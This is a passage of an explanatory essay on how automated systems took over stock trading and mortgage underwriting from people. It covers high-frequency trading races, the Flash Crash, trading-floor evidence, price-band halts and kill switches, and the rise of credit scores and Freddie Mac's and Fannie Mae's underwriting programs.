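Computers now match nearly all share trades in the United States. In June 2026 the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) counted 17 stock exchanges, up from eight in 2005, and reported that about half of all volume traded away from exchanges. The SEC proposed to scrap the trade-through rule, arguing that markets are now so fast and well connected that they do not need it. An SEC official expected the repeal to happen in early 2027, according to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026). Repeal would do little to bring the specialist back, since traders would still prefer venues that respond immediately.

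The number of orders that a person decides to place is harder to determine. A pension fund manager may choose a stock and leave an algorithm to make hundreds of trading decisions as it buys the stock in pieces through the day. At a high-frequency firm, people design the strategy but do not approve individual orders. The SEC wrote in 2010 that estimates typically attributed 50% or more of American stock trading to such firms.

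### What investors gained

Dealers earn the *spread*, the gap between the price at which they buy and the higher price at which they sell. If a dealer buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.04, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses four cents a share. A narrower spread makes trading cheaper.

In 2003 the NYSE introduced software that automatically updated its displayed prices, which people at the specialist's post had done by hand. Algorithms could then respond to fresh prices. The exchange introduced the software for a few stocks at a time, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld could compare stocks that already had it with stocks that did not. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) reports that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies, but that the effect on small companies was unclear.

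This is good evidence that algorithms made trading cheaper, because the staggered introduction separates their effect from other changes in the market. But the specialists were still working in 2003, so the experiment is better evidence for the benefit of adding machines to a market that people ran than for the benefit of removing the people.

Investors received most of the savings from lower trading costs before the last acceleration in trading. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) cites research showing that costs fell mainly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In 2005, when the SEC asked how quickly an automatic quotation should respond, the shortest interval anyone suggested was 250 milliseconds, according to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016). By 2010, some exchanges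 were responding in less than one millisecond.

### Why machines keep racing

Firms kept paying for speed because modern exchanges process messages continuously and one at a time, as Budish, Cramton and Shim explained in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Even if several firms learn the same news at the same moment, one of them must come first.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell shares in an index fund at £10.00. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and everyone can see that the fund is now worth £10.05. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, while five other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If all six are equally fast, the dealer has a one in six chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise, another firm buys the shares first and makes five pence a share at the dealer's expense, which traders call *sniping*.

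Dealers recover these losses from investors. Let *N* be the number of fast firms, *k* the number of such jumps in a day, and *g* the gain from trading at the old price. Let *n* be the number of trades with ordinary investors, and *h* the half of the spread that the dealer earns on each. The dealer's daily profit is

*n* × *h* − *k* × *g* × (*N* − 1)/*N*

and each sniper's is *k* × *g*/*N*. A firm can choose either role, so competition pushes the two profits together, which happens when

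*n* × *h* = *k* × *g*

This equation doesn't include speed or the number of firms. If every firm buys faster equipment, investors pay the same spread and the firms gain nothing for their money. But any firm that stays slow loses every race. The insurers in the previous section faced the same dilemma. Budish and colleagues found this pattern in trading between a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that both track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The typical profit opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011, while the profit from each stayed about the same.

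To stop the races, Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and fill them together at one price, so that being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. Ryan's auctions had worked in much the same way, but at human speed.

These races are hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out firms that try to trade at an old price but arrive too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts, for 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They looked for moments when several firms tried to take or cancel the same offer for shares in one of the 350 largest British companies.

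For a company among the largest 100, the study found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person who reacts in a fifth of a second takes at least 20,000 times as long as that. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but was processed first because of tiny random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms won more than four-fifths of them.

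The average race was worth only about £2. Averaged over all trading, the races cost investors 0.0042%, or 42 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. The London figures are based on direct observation, but the world total assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. Even if that total is right, the cost to a single investor is small. The researchers accept that electronic markets have made trading cheaper overall, but they object to the spending on speed, which brings investors almost nothing.

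### Three failures

Fast markets can also fail faster than people can understand what is happening, though how long a failure lasts matters less than one might expect. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came closest to being too fast for anyone to stop. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another. Their trades raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45. In the next 15 seconds or so, high-frequency firms traded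 more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Shares took longer to recover. Many firms had switched off their systems or withdrawn their orders, so some sell orders could be filled only at placeholder prices that dealers had never expected anyone to trade at. A few well-known companies traded at one cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges afterwards cancelled thousands of trades. The SEC later told a roundtable that for 20 minutes the markets had failed in their essential function of finding prices.

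The fund company had sold on this scale before, using a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May 2010 the same number took about 20 minutes. Part of what was missing in 2010 was the judgment of a trader who might have noticed the falling price and waited. American authorities said that deceptive orders placed in the same market by a London trader, Navinder Sarao, also contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to placing them.

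Knight Capital, one of the largest American share dealers, had much more time to react. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new trading software before 1 August 2012 missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software reused the signal that activated that function. When the market opened, the server began sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, about 1,500 a second, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

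People could have prevented this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function, but the firm had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. No second technician had checked the installation. Once the losses began, staff had the authority to intervene and about 45 minutes to do it, but they did not understand which server was failing or why. They therefore made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those as well.

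On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to the 2024 notice in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank, the same trader then overrode all 711 warnings in a pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling it in pieces, and it had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 15 minutes later.

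The trader was a human in the loop, with the power to stop the order and ample time to read the warnings. But traders often learn to click through warning windows, and this one could be dismissed without being read. The FCA and a second British regulator fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. The faults the FCA listed included the lack of a hard block, an automatic limit that would have rejected the entire order whatever the trader clicked.

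## What human control has survived in stock markets?

When the NYSE automated in 2006, it kept its trading floor and tried two ways of combining the people there with machines. Elsewhere in the stock market, people now mostly set limits, such as how far a price may fall before trading stops, instead of deciding on individual trades.

### Two attempts to keep a floor

Before the NYSE's first attempt, called Hybrid, its computers filled only orders of less than 1,000 shares. Hybrid removed that limit but kept the specialists who ran the auctions, so customers could choose between an instant computer trade and an auction. While a specialist gathered orders for an auction, the computer went on filling orders in the same stock. "The order walks away from you," one specialist told Beunza and Millo. Hybrid was also much slower than rival exchanges' systems, but faster computers would not have saved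 the specialists from losing orders this way.

Specialists and floor brokers handled 29% of the exchange's volume in 2005 and 11% in the first half of 2007. One specialist firm handed back its licence without trying to sell it, because it thought the licence was worthless.

Under the second attempt, the Next Generation Model of November 2008, computers ran ordinary trading between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., and people ran auctions at the open, at the close and when a price moved unusually far. The opening and closing auctions were the easiest to keep under human control, because the rule requiring a response within one second did not apply to them and because speed matters less in an auction. Under Hybrid, these auctions had already brought in as much as 70% of specialists' income.

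Specialists became "designated market makers". They gave up their advance view of customers' orders in return for trading algorithms and subsidies from the exchange. According to the SEC, they had to meet a minimum requirement for posting prices, but they no longer had the "negative obligations" that had restricted their trading for their own benefit.

Beunza and Millo watched one of them at work in 2009. He stood in front of six screens, and for an hour no broker came to talk to him. He said he used to follow the buying and selling until he felt in his belly that the price had turned. Now his algorithm bought whenever a price moved more than three dollars from its average. This is relocated judgment, because his experience shaped the rule but he no longer chose each trade.

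Brokers got handheld computers that could send orders to the exchange's matching software and messages to one another. One broker showed the researchers how he could ask a colleague about a stock by sending a question mark. The colleague replied "just stray. sorry", meaning he knew nothing useful. An NYSE official worried that brokers still talked among themselves but no longer talked to the market makers.

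By 2009 floor traders accounted for 22% of the exchange's volume, twice their share two years earlier. That figure includes trades by their algorithms, so it overstates how much of the trading people decided. The exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed stopped falling and stayed at about 27% for a few years, then slipped to 24% in 2012. The new design, with the help of the subsidies, kept floor traders in business but did not win back the trade they had lost.

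Beunza and Millo doubted that human control would last. Traders who run auctions for a few minutes a day may keep their own skills, but they may not be able to train successors. Bainbridge had made the same point about industrial plants.

### How a pause brought people back

The NYSE's switch from computer to human trading was called a liquidity replenishment point, a price at which automatic trading in a stock stopped. NYSE's *Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC* describes the last version. For a heavily traded share priced between $50 and $100, the trigger lay between 50 cents and a dollar from the last sale. With a last sale at $60 and a margin of one dollar, it worked like this:

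1. The exchange's computer set triggers at $59 and $61, and recalculated them every 30 seconds.
2. A large sell order arrived, and the computer filled it automatically against the best offers to buy, down to $59.
3. If the rest of the order could trade only below $59, the computer stopped filling orders on that side of the market. It also marked the NYSE's price as one that was not available for immediate trading.
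4. The designated market maker, who had a duty to help trading along, looked for buyers among the brokers, bought with the firm's own money if necessary, and arranged a trade by hand.
5. Automatic trading resumed, and the computer set new triggers.

On a normal day the exchange had about 50 of these pauses. On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, it had more than 70,000, an average of about 21 per listed stock. People are unlikely to have held an auction in each one, so some of the benefit probably came from the pause itself.

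### The floor in the Flash Crash

After the crash, exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. if their price was at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40, the SEC's chair explained that month. Exchanges without a floor had to cancel more than 15,000 trades, 12,306 of them on Nasdaq. The NYSE floor cancelled none. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner, cancelled 4,903, so the NYSE's name and management do not explain the difference.

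Beunza and Millo give the credit to the people on the trading floor. When shares in Procter & Gamble began to plunge, brokers ran to the market maker's post and conferred. They knew of no news that could explain the fall. One trader there said market makers had to remember that "what's happening everywhere else is not real." The stock's lowest price was $56 at the NYSE and $39 elsewhere. Market makers also had a duty to keep trading, while high-frequency firms could stop.

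However, the count of cancelled trades overstates how well the floor did. The NYSE floor handled only stocks listed on the NYSE, and about 83% of the securities with cancelled trades were listed elsewhere. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which the floor's traders had no chance to misprice. A fair comparison covers only the 56 NYSE-listed securities in which some exchange had to cancel trades. The floor still did better in those, because they traded there too and it cancelled nothing. The count also leaves out smaller errors, such as the Procter & Gamble trades at $39, which were not cancelled because that price was less than 60% below the earlier one.

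Results also varied among the exchanges without trading floors. BATS cancelled roughly one in every 1,100 trades made on it in those 20 minutes, and Nasdaq one in every 170. One possible reason is that BATS did not automatically renew the placeholder prices at which the most absurd trades took place. If so, a software change would have prevented many of the bad trades without anyone on a trading floor.

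Another interpretation is that the NYSE avoided bad trades by diverting them to other exchanges. While the NYSE paused trading in a stock, other exchanges could ignore the NYSE's price for it. Sellers who would not wait could send their orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, where they pushed the price down further. Larry Leibowitz, an NYSE executive, told the Senate that some marketplaces had stopped interacting with one another and that this had made matters worse (*Written Statement of Larry Leibowitz*, 2010).

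The exchange's lawyer answered that its share of trading had risen from 21% on earlier days to 26% in the half hour around the crash. The NYSE therefore did not simply withdraw, but the 26% is an average over all its stocks for 30 minutes and does not show where sellers went in the seconds when a particular stock was paused. Diverted orders may still have deepened the fall in some NYSE-listed stocks, though they cannot directly explain the cancelled trades in funds that never traded on the floor.

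The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the people from the effect of the pause, because Arca had neither a floor nor a way of switching to manual trading. In the futures market, an automatic halt of five seconds, too short for anyone to hold an auction, had been enough for prices to start recovering.

### What happened when the floor closed

The NYSE suspended floor trading on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19, which allowed researchers to see what the market was like without it. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

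effect = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose that spreads widened from 10 to 16 cents on NYSE stocks and from 10 to 15 cents on Nasdaq stocks. Presumably the pandemic caused five cents of the widening in both groups, and the closure caused the extra cent on NYSE stocks.

With the floor closed, spreads widened and pricing errors grew on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. A pricing error is a temporary gap between a share's price and what the available information suggests it is worth. The increase in these errors was 2% to 6%, according to University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The effect on any one trade is small. A price that typically strayed ten cents from the share's value with the floor open would have strayed between 10.2 and 10.6 cents with it closed.

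The exchange later reopened the floor in two different partial steps, and the difference between them let Brogaard and colleagues look for the reason. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch also pointed out that a client can give a broker some discretion in carrying out an order.

This is better evidence than the Flash Crash, because only one of the two exchanges lost its floor and the researchers measured ordinary trading as well as disasters. It still assumes that the two groups of stocks would have changed in the same way if the floor had stayed open. That is hard to assume for March 2020, because the pandemic hurt some industries much more than others.

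Research on the closing auction is less favourable to the floor. The NYSE lets floor brokers submit orders to the auction later than anyone else, and Nasdaq has no such exception. *Vestigial Tails?*, a study of both auctions, found that price changes at the close were more likely to reverse on the NYSE. If a late order lifts a share price from $50.00 to $50.20 and the price soon falls back, the order moved the price without adding information. The study attributes the reversals to larger last-minute imbalances between buyers and sellers, and reports that evidence from the floor's 2020 closure supports this explanation. Roesch, by contrast, listed auction quality among the things that got worse when the floor closed.

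*Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets*, a Markets Media article that favours Nasdaq's design, reported that prices before the daily close were slightly steadier on Nasdaq even while the NYSE floor was open. Nasdaq's advantage grew by more than 0.03 percentage points the week the floor shut. The article uses this against the NYSE, but the wider gap suggests that the floor had been helping to steady prices.

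Both lines of research can be right if the floor improves prices during the day and its privileges distort them at the close. An exchange could give anyone the right to send late orders, so the harm at the close counts against that privilege, not against the brokers' judgment.

### Limits that people set in advance

Exchanges halt trading when prices cross limits that people set beforehand. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. Falling prices triggered these market-wide halts four times in March 2020.

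In response to the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed a five-minute trading pause for any single stock that fell 10% within five minutes. Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced that pause. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for a large company, and exchanges may not trade the stock outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading the stock for five minutes.

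The NYSE phased out its liquidity replenishment points as the bands came in. Beunza and Millo had warned that single-stock halts could threaten the floor by taking away its power to switch to manual trading. The bands fix one weakness of the old system, which was that sellers could go elsewhere when the NYSE paused alone. Now every exchange pauses together, so sellers have to wait and no exchange loses business to its rivals by pausing. Competition therefore gives exchanges no reason to drop the safeguard.

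A five-minute trading pause gives people time to look for news, correct a mistaken order or decide to buy. Nobody has to, and algorithms can resubmit their orders as soon as trading resumes. The person who chose the 5% price band used judgment, but without knowing which stock would fall or why.

Brokers have to set limits too. Some used to save time by letting clients' computers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, ended this by requiring brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market. The checks must reject orders that exceed a client's credit limit or look like mistakes. Since all brokers have to run them, none can attract clients by skipping them.

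In the Citigroup case, a hard limit of $1 billion would have allowed an order 17 times as large as the one the trader intended and still rejected the mistaken one. Smaller errors are harder to catch this way. A firm that sets its limit too low will block genuine orders and annoy its traders, who will press for a higher one.

A *kill switch* cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A person can trigger it, or it can trigger automatically when losses or positions pass a threshold. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the losses built up evenly, a switch pressed after five minutes would have saved roughly $410 million, and the person pressing it would not have needed to know which server was at fault. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the market access rule, and it paid $12 million.

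Kill switches let a person who is supervising a firm's whole stream of orders stop it. This is much easier than judging each order, because a person can see that something looks wrong when a firm is trading far more than usual, even if they can't explain it. They still have to be watching, and be willing to stop a system that might turn out to be working properly.

### A delay too short for people

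IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) to protect dealers from sniping. According to the appeals court opinion reproduced in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), IEX's software detects when prices on different exchanges are out of step and updates the prices of orders on IEX while new orders are still in the coil.

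Suppose a dealer on IEX offers an option, a contract to buy or sell a share at a set price, for $2.00. The share price then jumps on another exchange, making the option worth $2.05. A fast firm's order to buy at $2.00 reaches IEX 100 microseconds after the jump, and the coil delays it by another 350. If IEX's software takes 200 microseconds to detect the jump and raise the dealer's price, the order comes out of the coil 250 microseconds too late to buy at $2.00.

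The delay at IEX changes which machine acts first, but it is hundreds of times shorter than a human reaction, so it does not return any decision to a person. People at IEX chose the length of the cable that creates the delay and how the software detects a price change, and dealers decide whether to use the protection.

IEX first used the delay for shares, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's approval of it. In September 2025 the SEC also approved IEX Options, a planned electronic venue with no trading floor, according to Bloomberg Law's *IEX Wins SEC Approval for New Venue Looking to Upend Options* (2025). Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, challenged the approval in court. It disputed that sniping was a problem in options markets and that IEX's software would target it accurately. It also argued that the venue would discriminate unfairly and burden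 competition, and that its prices should not count as "protected" prices, which other venues must respect.

A panel of three judges rejected all these arguments on 29 May 2026. Their opinion put investors' losses to such trading at more than $5 billion a year, close to Aquilina and colleagues' worldwide estimate for shares. Under the ruling, a price can keep its protection when it takes 350 microseconds to reach, whereas the specialist's price on the NYSE floor lost its protection in 2005 because it could take 30 seconds.

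Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the SEC had acknowledged that the mechanism would directly benefit some of IEX's dealers over other traders. Investors also gain if competition makes those dealers pass on their savings through narrower spreads, but the dealers can keep the savings if competition on IEX Options is weak.

The venue probably opened in October 2026. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* lists tentative dates from 2 to 30 October for adding options in six batches. On 5 October OCC (2026), the clearing house that guarantees and settles options trades, announced that it would do so for the new exchange. The announcement is consistent with an opening on schedule, but neither source records a first trade.

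## How did lending decisions pass from loan officers to scores?

Lenders came to rely on scores for most of their decisions because scores were cheap to apply and usually predicted default better than people did, and because the two dominant buyers of American mortgages preferred them. Lenders never faced the microsecond races that drove human traders off trading floors, since a mortgage applicant can wait days for an answer.

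### What a loan officer considered

*Hard information* about an applicant consists of facts that anyone can record as numbers and pass on, such as income, savings and missed payments. *Soft information* is what a loan officer learns by dealing with the applicant, such as whether a shopkeeper's plan for a second shop makes sense. It is hard to write down, and a colleague in another office can't easily check it.

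Before 1990, American mortgage underwriters, the staff who assess the risk of a loan, first checked applications against a set of limits. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) calls these limits knockout rules. Monthly debt payments, for example, could not normally exceed 36% of income. Applications that met every limit were easy to approve, but the rest needed judgment. An underwriter might approve an applicant with heavy debts who was making a large down payment or had always paid on time. The developers of an early underwriting program at the lender Countrywide described this skill as "an art that is taught from one generation of underwriters to the next".

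Loan officers could not learn underwriting well from experience, because few borrowers default and those who do may take years. Avery, Bostic and colleagues, in *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, cite an analysis of nearly 425,000 mortgages from 1975 to 1983, of which 2.16% had ended in default by the end of 1992. People who build statistical models traditionally want at least 1,500 defaults to learn from, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). At a 2.16% default rate, an underwriter who approved 500 loans a year would see about 11 defaults from each year's loans and would need about 139 years of lending to reach 1,500.

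### How a score works

To build a credit score, a statistician takes records of old loans and looks for the characteristics that best separate borrowers who repaid from those who didn't. A typical model uses eight to fifteen of them. The usual method assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the chance of default, each *x* is a characteristic of the borrower or the loan, and each *b* is its weight. The statistician converts the weights into points, and the lender adds up an applicant's points and compares the total with a cut-off. The best-known American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, with the highest scores for the safest borrowers. The Federal Reserve Board reports that about 40% of new accounts went seriously wrong among people who scored below 520, compared with less than 1% among those who scored 760 or more.

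In the 1990s Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, produced a one-page scorecard called the Gold Measure Worksheet. More points meant more risk, and Freddie Mac's limit was 15. Foote and colleagues used the worksheet to score three invented loans.

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
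| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Months of savings in reserve | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| **Total** | **14** | **17** | **15** |

Loans A and C pass and Loan B fails. An underwriter who strictly applied the 36% limit on debt payments would have refused A and C, while B was well under the limit. The worksheet lets a strength make up for a weakness, as an experienced underwriter would, but it uses data from thousands of past loans to set how much each one counts.

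Somebody still has to choose the cut-off. If a lender earns *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *l* on one that defaults, it breaks even when the chance of default is

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

If a lender gains $1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $9,000 when the borrower defaults, it should accept applicants whose chance of default is below 10%. If it can sell its loans and pass on most of the losses, so that it loses only $1,000 on a default, it can expect to profit from any applicant whose chance of default is below 50%. Avery and colleagues point out that clusters of defaults also lower the value of neighbouring homes, which *l*, the lender's own loss, doesn't include.

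### Bureaus, computers and the law

Department stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks and card issuers did too. At first, lenders had to build their scores mainly from their own customers' records. Credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' payment records and sell them to lenders, had existed since the 19th century, but even in the 1960s the largest covered only a few cities. Computers let the bureaus merge into a national system by the 1980s, so a lender could score people it had never dealt with.

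A scoring system is expensive to build, but applying it to a few million applicants costs little more than applying it to a few hundred. The Federal Reserve Board thinks credit card lending at today's scale and prices would probably have been impossible without credit scoring. Many scored decisions therefore did not replace a loan officer's decision, because no lender would have paid an officer to consider a $500 credit limit.

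The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gave lenders another reason to use scores. It outlawed credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and other grounds in 1976. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a scoring system may not use such characteristics, and may consider age only if the system is statistically sound. A lender with a scorecard could show that it had applied the same rule to every applicant, instead of having to defend thousands of separate judgments by its officers.

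Overrides reopened that risk. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that lenders who override scores inconsistently may end up treating similar applicants differently on grounds that the law forbids. The law did not require scores, but it made human discretion a legal hazard. (European law has moved the other way, as "Do laws that require a human decision work?" explains.)

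Mortgage lenders were slower to adopt scores because they doubted that a borrower's record on credit cards could predict default on a loan backed by a house. Some first tried to program computers to imitate their underwriters. By 1995 the industry was questioning the accuracy of these systems, which copied the underwriters' reasoning without testing whether it was right.

### How two loan buyers spread the method

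Freddie Mac and its larger rival, Fannie Mae, are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. In July 1995 a Freddie Mac executive, Michael Stamper, wrote to the lenders that sold the company loans. He recommended a basic review of borrowers with a FICO score above 660, a fuller one for those between 620 and 660, and "a particularly detailed review" below 620. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within a few months.

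That year both companies also released automated underwriting programs, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. If Loan Prospector rated a loan "accept", Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis. If the rating was "caution", a person had to underwrite the loan before Freddie Mac would consider it.

Competition on cost did not make lenders rush to install the programs. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and that one lender said it loved the program but found it "still not cost-effective". Lenders mostly chose the program of whichever company already bought their loans. Competing software could apply the two companies' published rules but not the secret rules inside the companies' own programs. Many lenders also used the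 program they chose for loans they meant to keep, because an "accept" showed that a loan met the standards of the prime market.

In the first half of 1997, lenders still ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either program. Use rose sharply in 1998, when falling interest rates brought a surge of refinancing applications. Without the programs, lenders would have had to hire underwriters quickly, and there were not enough of them. By 2001 the two programs handled just over 60% of eligible loans, and in 2023 they handled about two-thirds of all new American mortgages.

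The buyers' power therefore started the change, and a shortage of staff sped it up. One company's decision about which loans to buy changed the work of thousands of lenders, and none of them had to worry that a rival would keep to the old rules. The buyers' power also preserved some human review, because lenders had to pay someone to underwrite any "caution" loan they wanted to sell.

### What automation saved

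Before automation, in the refinancing boom of 1992–93, an approved loan took an average of two months to close. Gates, Waldron and Zorn wrote in *Automated Underwriting* (2003) that programs had cut the time to process an application from days or weeks to minutes. They cited a Fannie Mae estimate that this lowered the cost of making a loan by as much as $1,500.

The effect on borrowers was smaller. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with similar lenders that used neither program. Automation made home purchase loans close 3.6 days sooner and refusals come 11.3 days sooner. A lender still has to value the house and check the documents, so a two-minute decision removes only one of the delays.

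The programs' new rules mattered more than their speed. Desktop Underwriter at first applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules, while Loan Prospector used statistical rules that often allowed much larger debts. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of the two programs, which let them separate the effect of the new rules from that of automation. Among lenders that used the statistical rules, the share of loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, from 22%.

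### A contest between underwriters and a worksheet

Freddie Mac tested its method on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender under a programme for lower-income borrowers. Its staff used the Gold Measure Worksheet to score 700 of them in a few hours and judged about half good enough to buy. Human underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000. They also approved about half, but not the same loans.

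Over the next three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they approved. John Straka, who described the contest in 2000, wrote that the underwriters' ratings performed "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

Gates and colleagues, who worked for Freddie Mac, report how the 1995 version of Loan Prospector would have rated the same loans. The table gives each group's share of the loans and its rate of serious delinquency (payments at least 90 days late), with the whole sample's average set to 1.00.

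| | Underwriters accepted | Underwriters rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Program accepted** | 24% of loans; rate 0.21 | 21% of loans; rate 0.21 |
| **Program rated "caution"** | 28% of loans; rate 1.75 | 28% of loans; rate 1.52 |

Once the program had rated a loan, the underwriters' opinion added no useful information. Among the loans the program accepted, those the underwriters disliked did as well as those they liked. Letting the underwriters override the program would have made the results worse.

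However, the original lender's underwriters had already approved all of these loans, so the contest could not show how many bad applicants they had turned away. The reviewers presumably worked from files, without soft information. Freddie Mac was also testing its own product. Still, these limitations cannot explain a ninefold difference in short-term delinquency between the worksheet's two groups, and the reviewers had six months to assess the loans.

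### What happened to lower-income applicants

Freddie Mac used its more accurate program, Loan Prospector, to lend to more people. When Gates and colleagues ran applications from 2002 through successive versions of it, the 1995 version accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households and the 2002 version accepted 83%.

Part of that increase came from a looser cut-off. When Freddie Mac's staff rescored the loans from the contest, the 1995 version accepted 45% of them, with a delinquency rate about one-fifth of the average. The 2000 version accepted 87%, with a rate 0.70 times the average. That was still better than the 1.04 times for the loans that the underwriters accepted, but the company had clearly decided to take more risk. The judgment about how much risk to accept had moved to a few people at Freddie Mac, who made it for the whole country.

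Gates and colleagues also found that, among lower-income neighbourhoods, lenders approved more applications where they used Loan Prospector more. The approval rate was 5.7 percentage points higher in high-use neighbourhoods than in low-use ones, after adjusting for credit scores and other differences. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may have used the program more where they expected approvals.

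A single lender's score could have the opposite effect. In *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, Collins, Harvey and Nigro examined 2,266 applications for unsecured home improvement loans that one large regional bank received in 1996. Holding the overall refusal rate at about 42%, they calculated how much more often lower-income applicants would have been refused than higher-income ones under different methods.

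| How the bank decides | Extra refusals of lower-income applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau's score alone | 11.4 |
| Model of a typical underwriter | 13.0 |
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 |
| The bank's own custom score alone | 30.8 |

The custom score's ten factors included income, the applicant's highest credit limit and the number of enquiries from finance companies, which lower-income borrowers use more. When Collins and colleagues re-estimated the ten factors from the bank's decisions, the gap was 24.7 points. It fell to 14.4 without those three factors.

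This evidence is more about which factors were used than about whether a person or a machine decided. The "typical underwriter" was itself an equation that combined the bureau's score with past payment problems and any earlier dealings with the bank. Collins and colleagues also had no repayment records, so they could not tell whether the applicants rejected under the custom score were good borrowers or risky ones. Freddie Mac had repayment records and gave income relatively little weight, partly because the ratio of debt payments to income had predicted default poorly. Automation helped lower-income applicants when a lender tested its assumptions against repayment records and then chose to lend more.

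Scores can also reduce an officer's opportunity to discriminate. The Philadelphia Fed (2022) concluded that automated underwriting seems to reduce but not eliminate discrimination in mortgage lending.

### The 620 threshold and the housing crash

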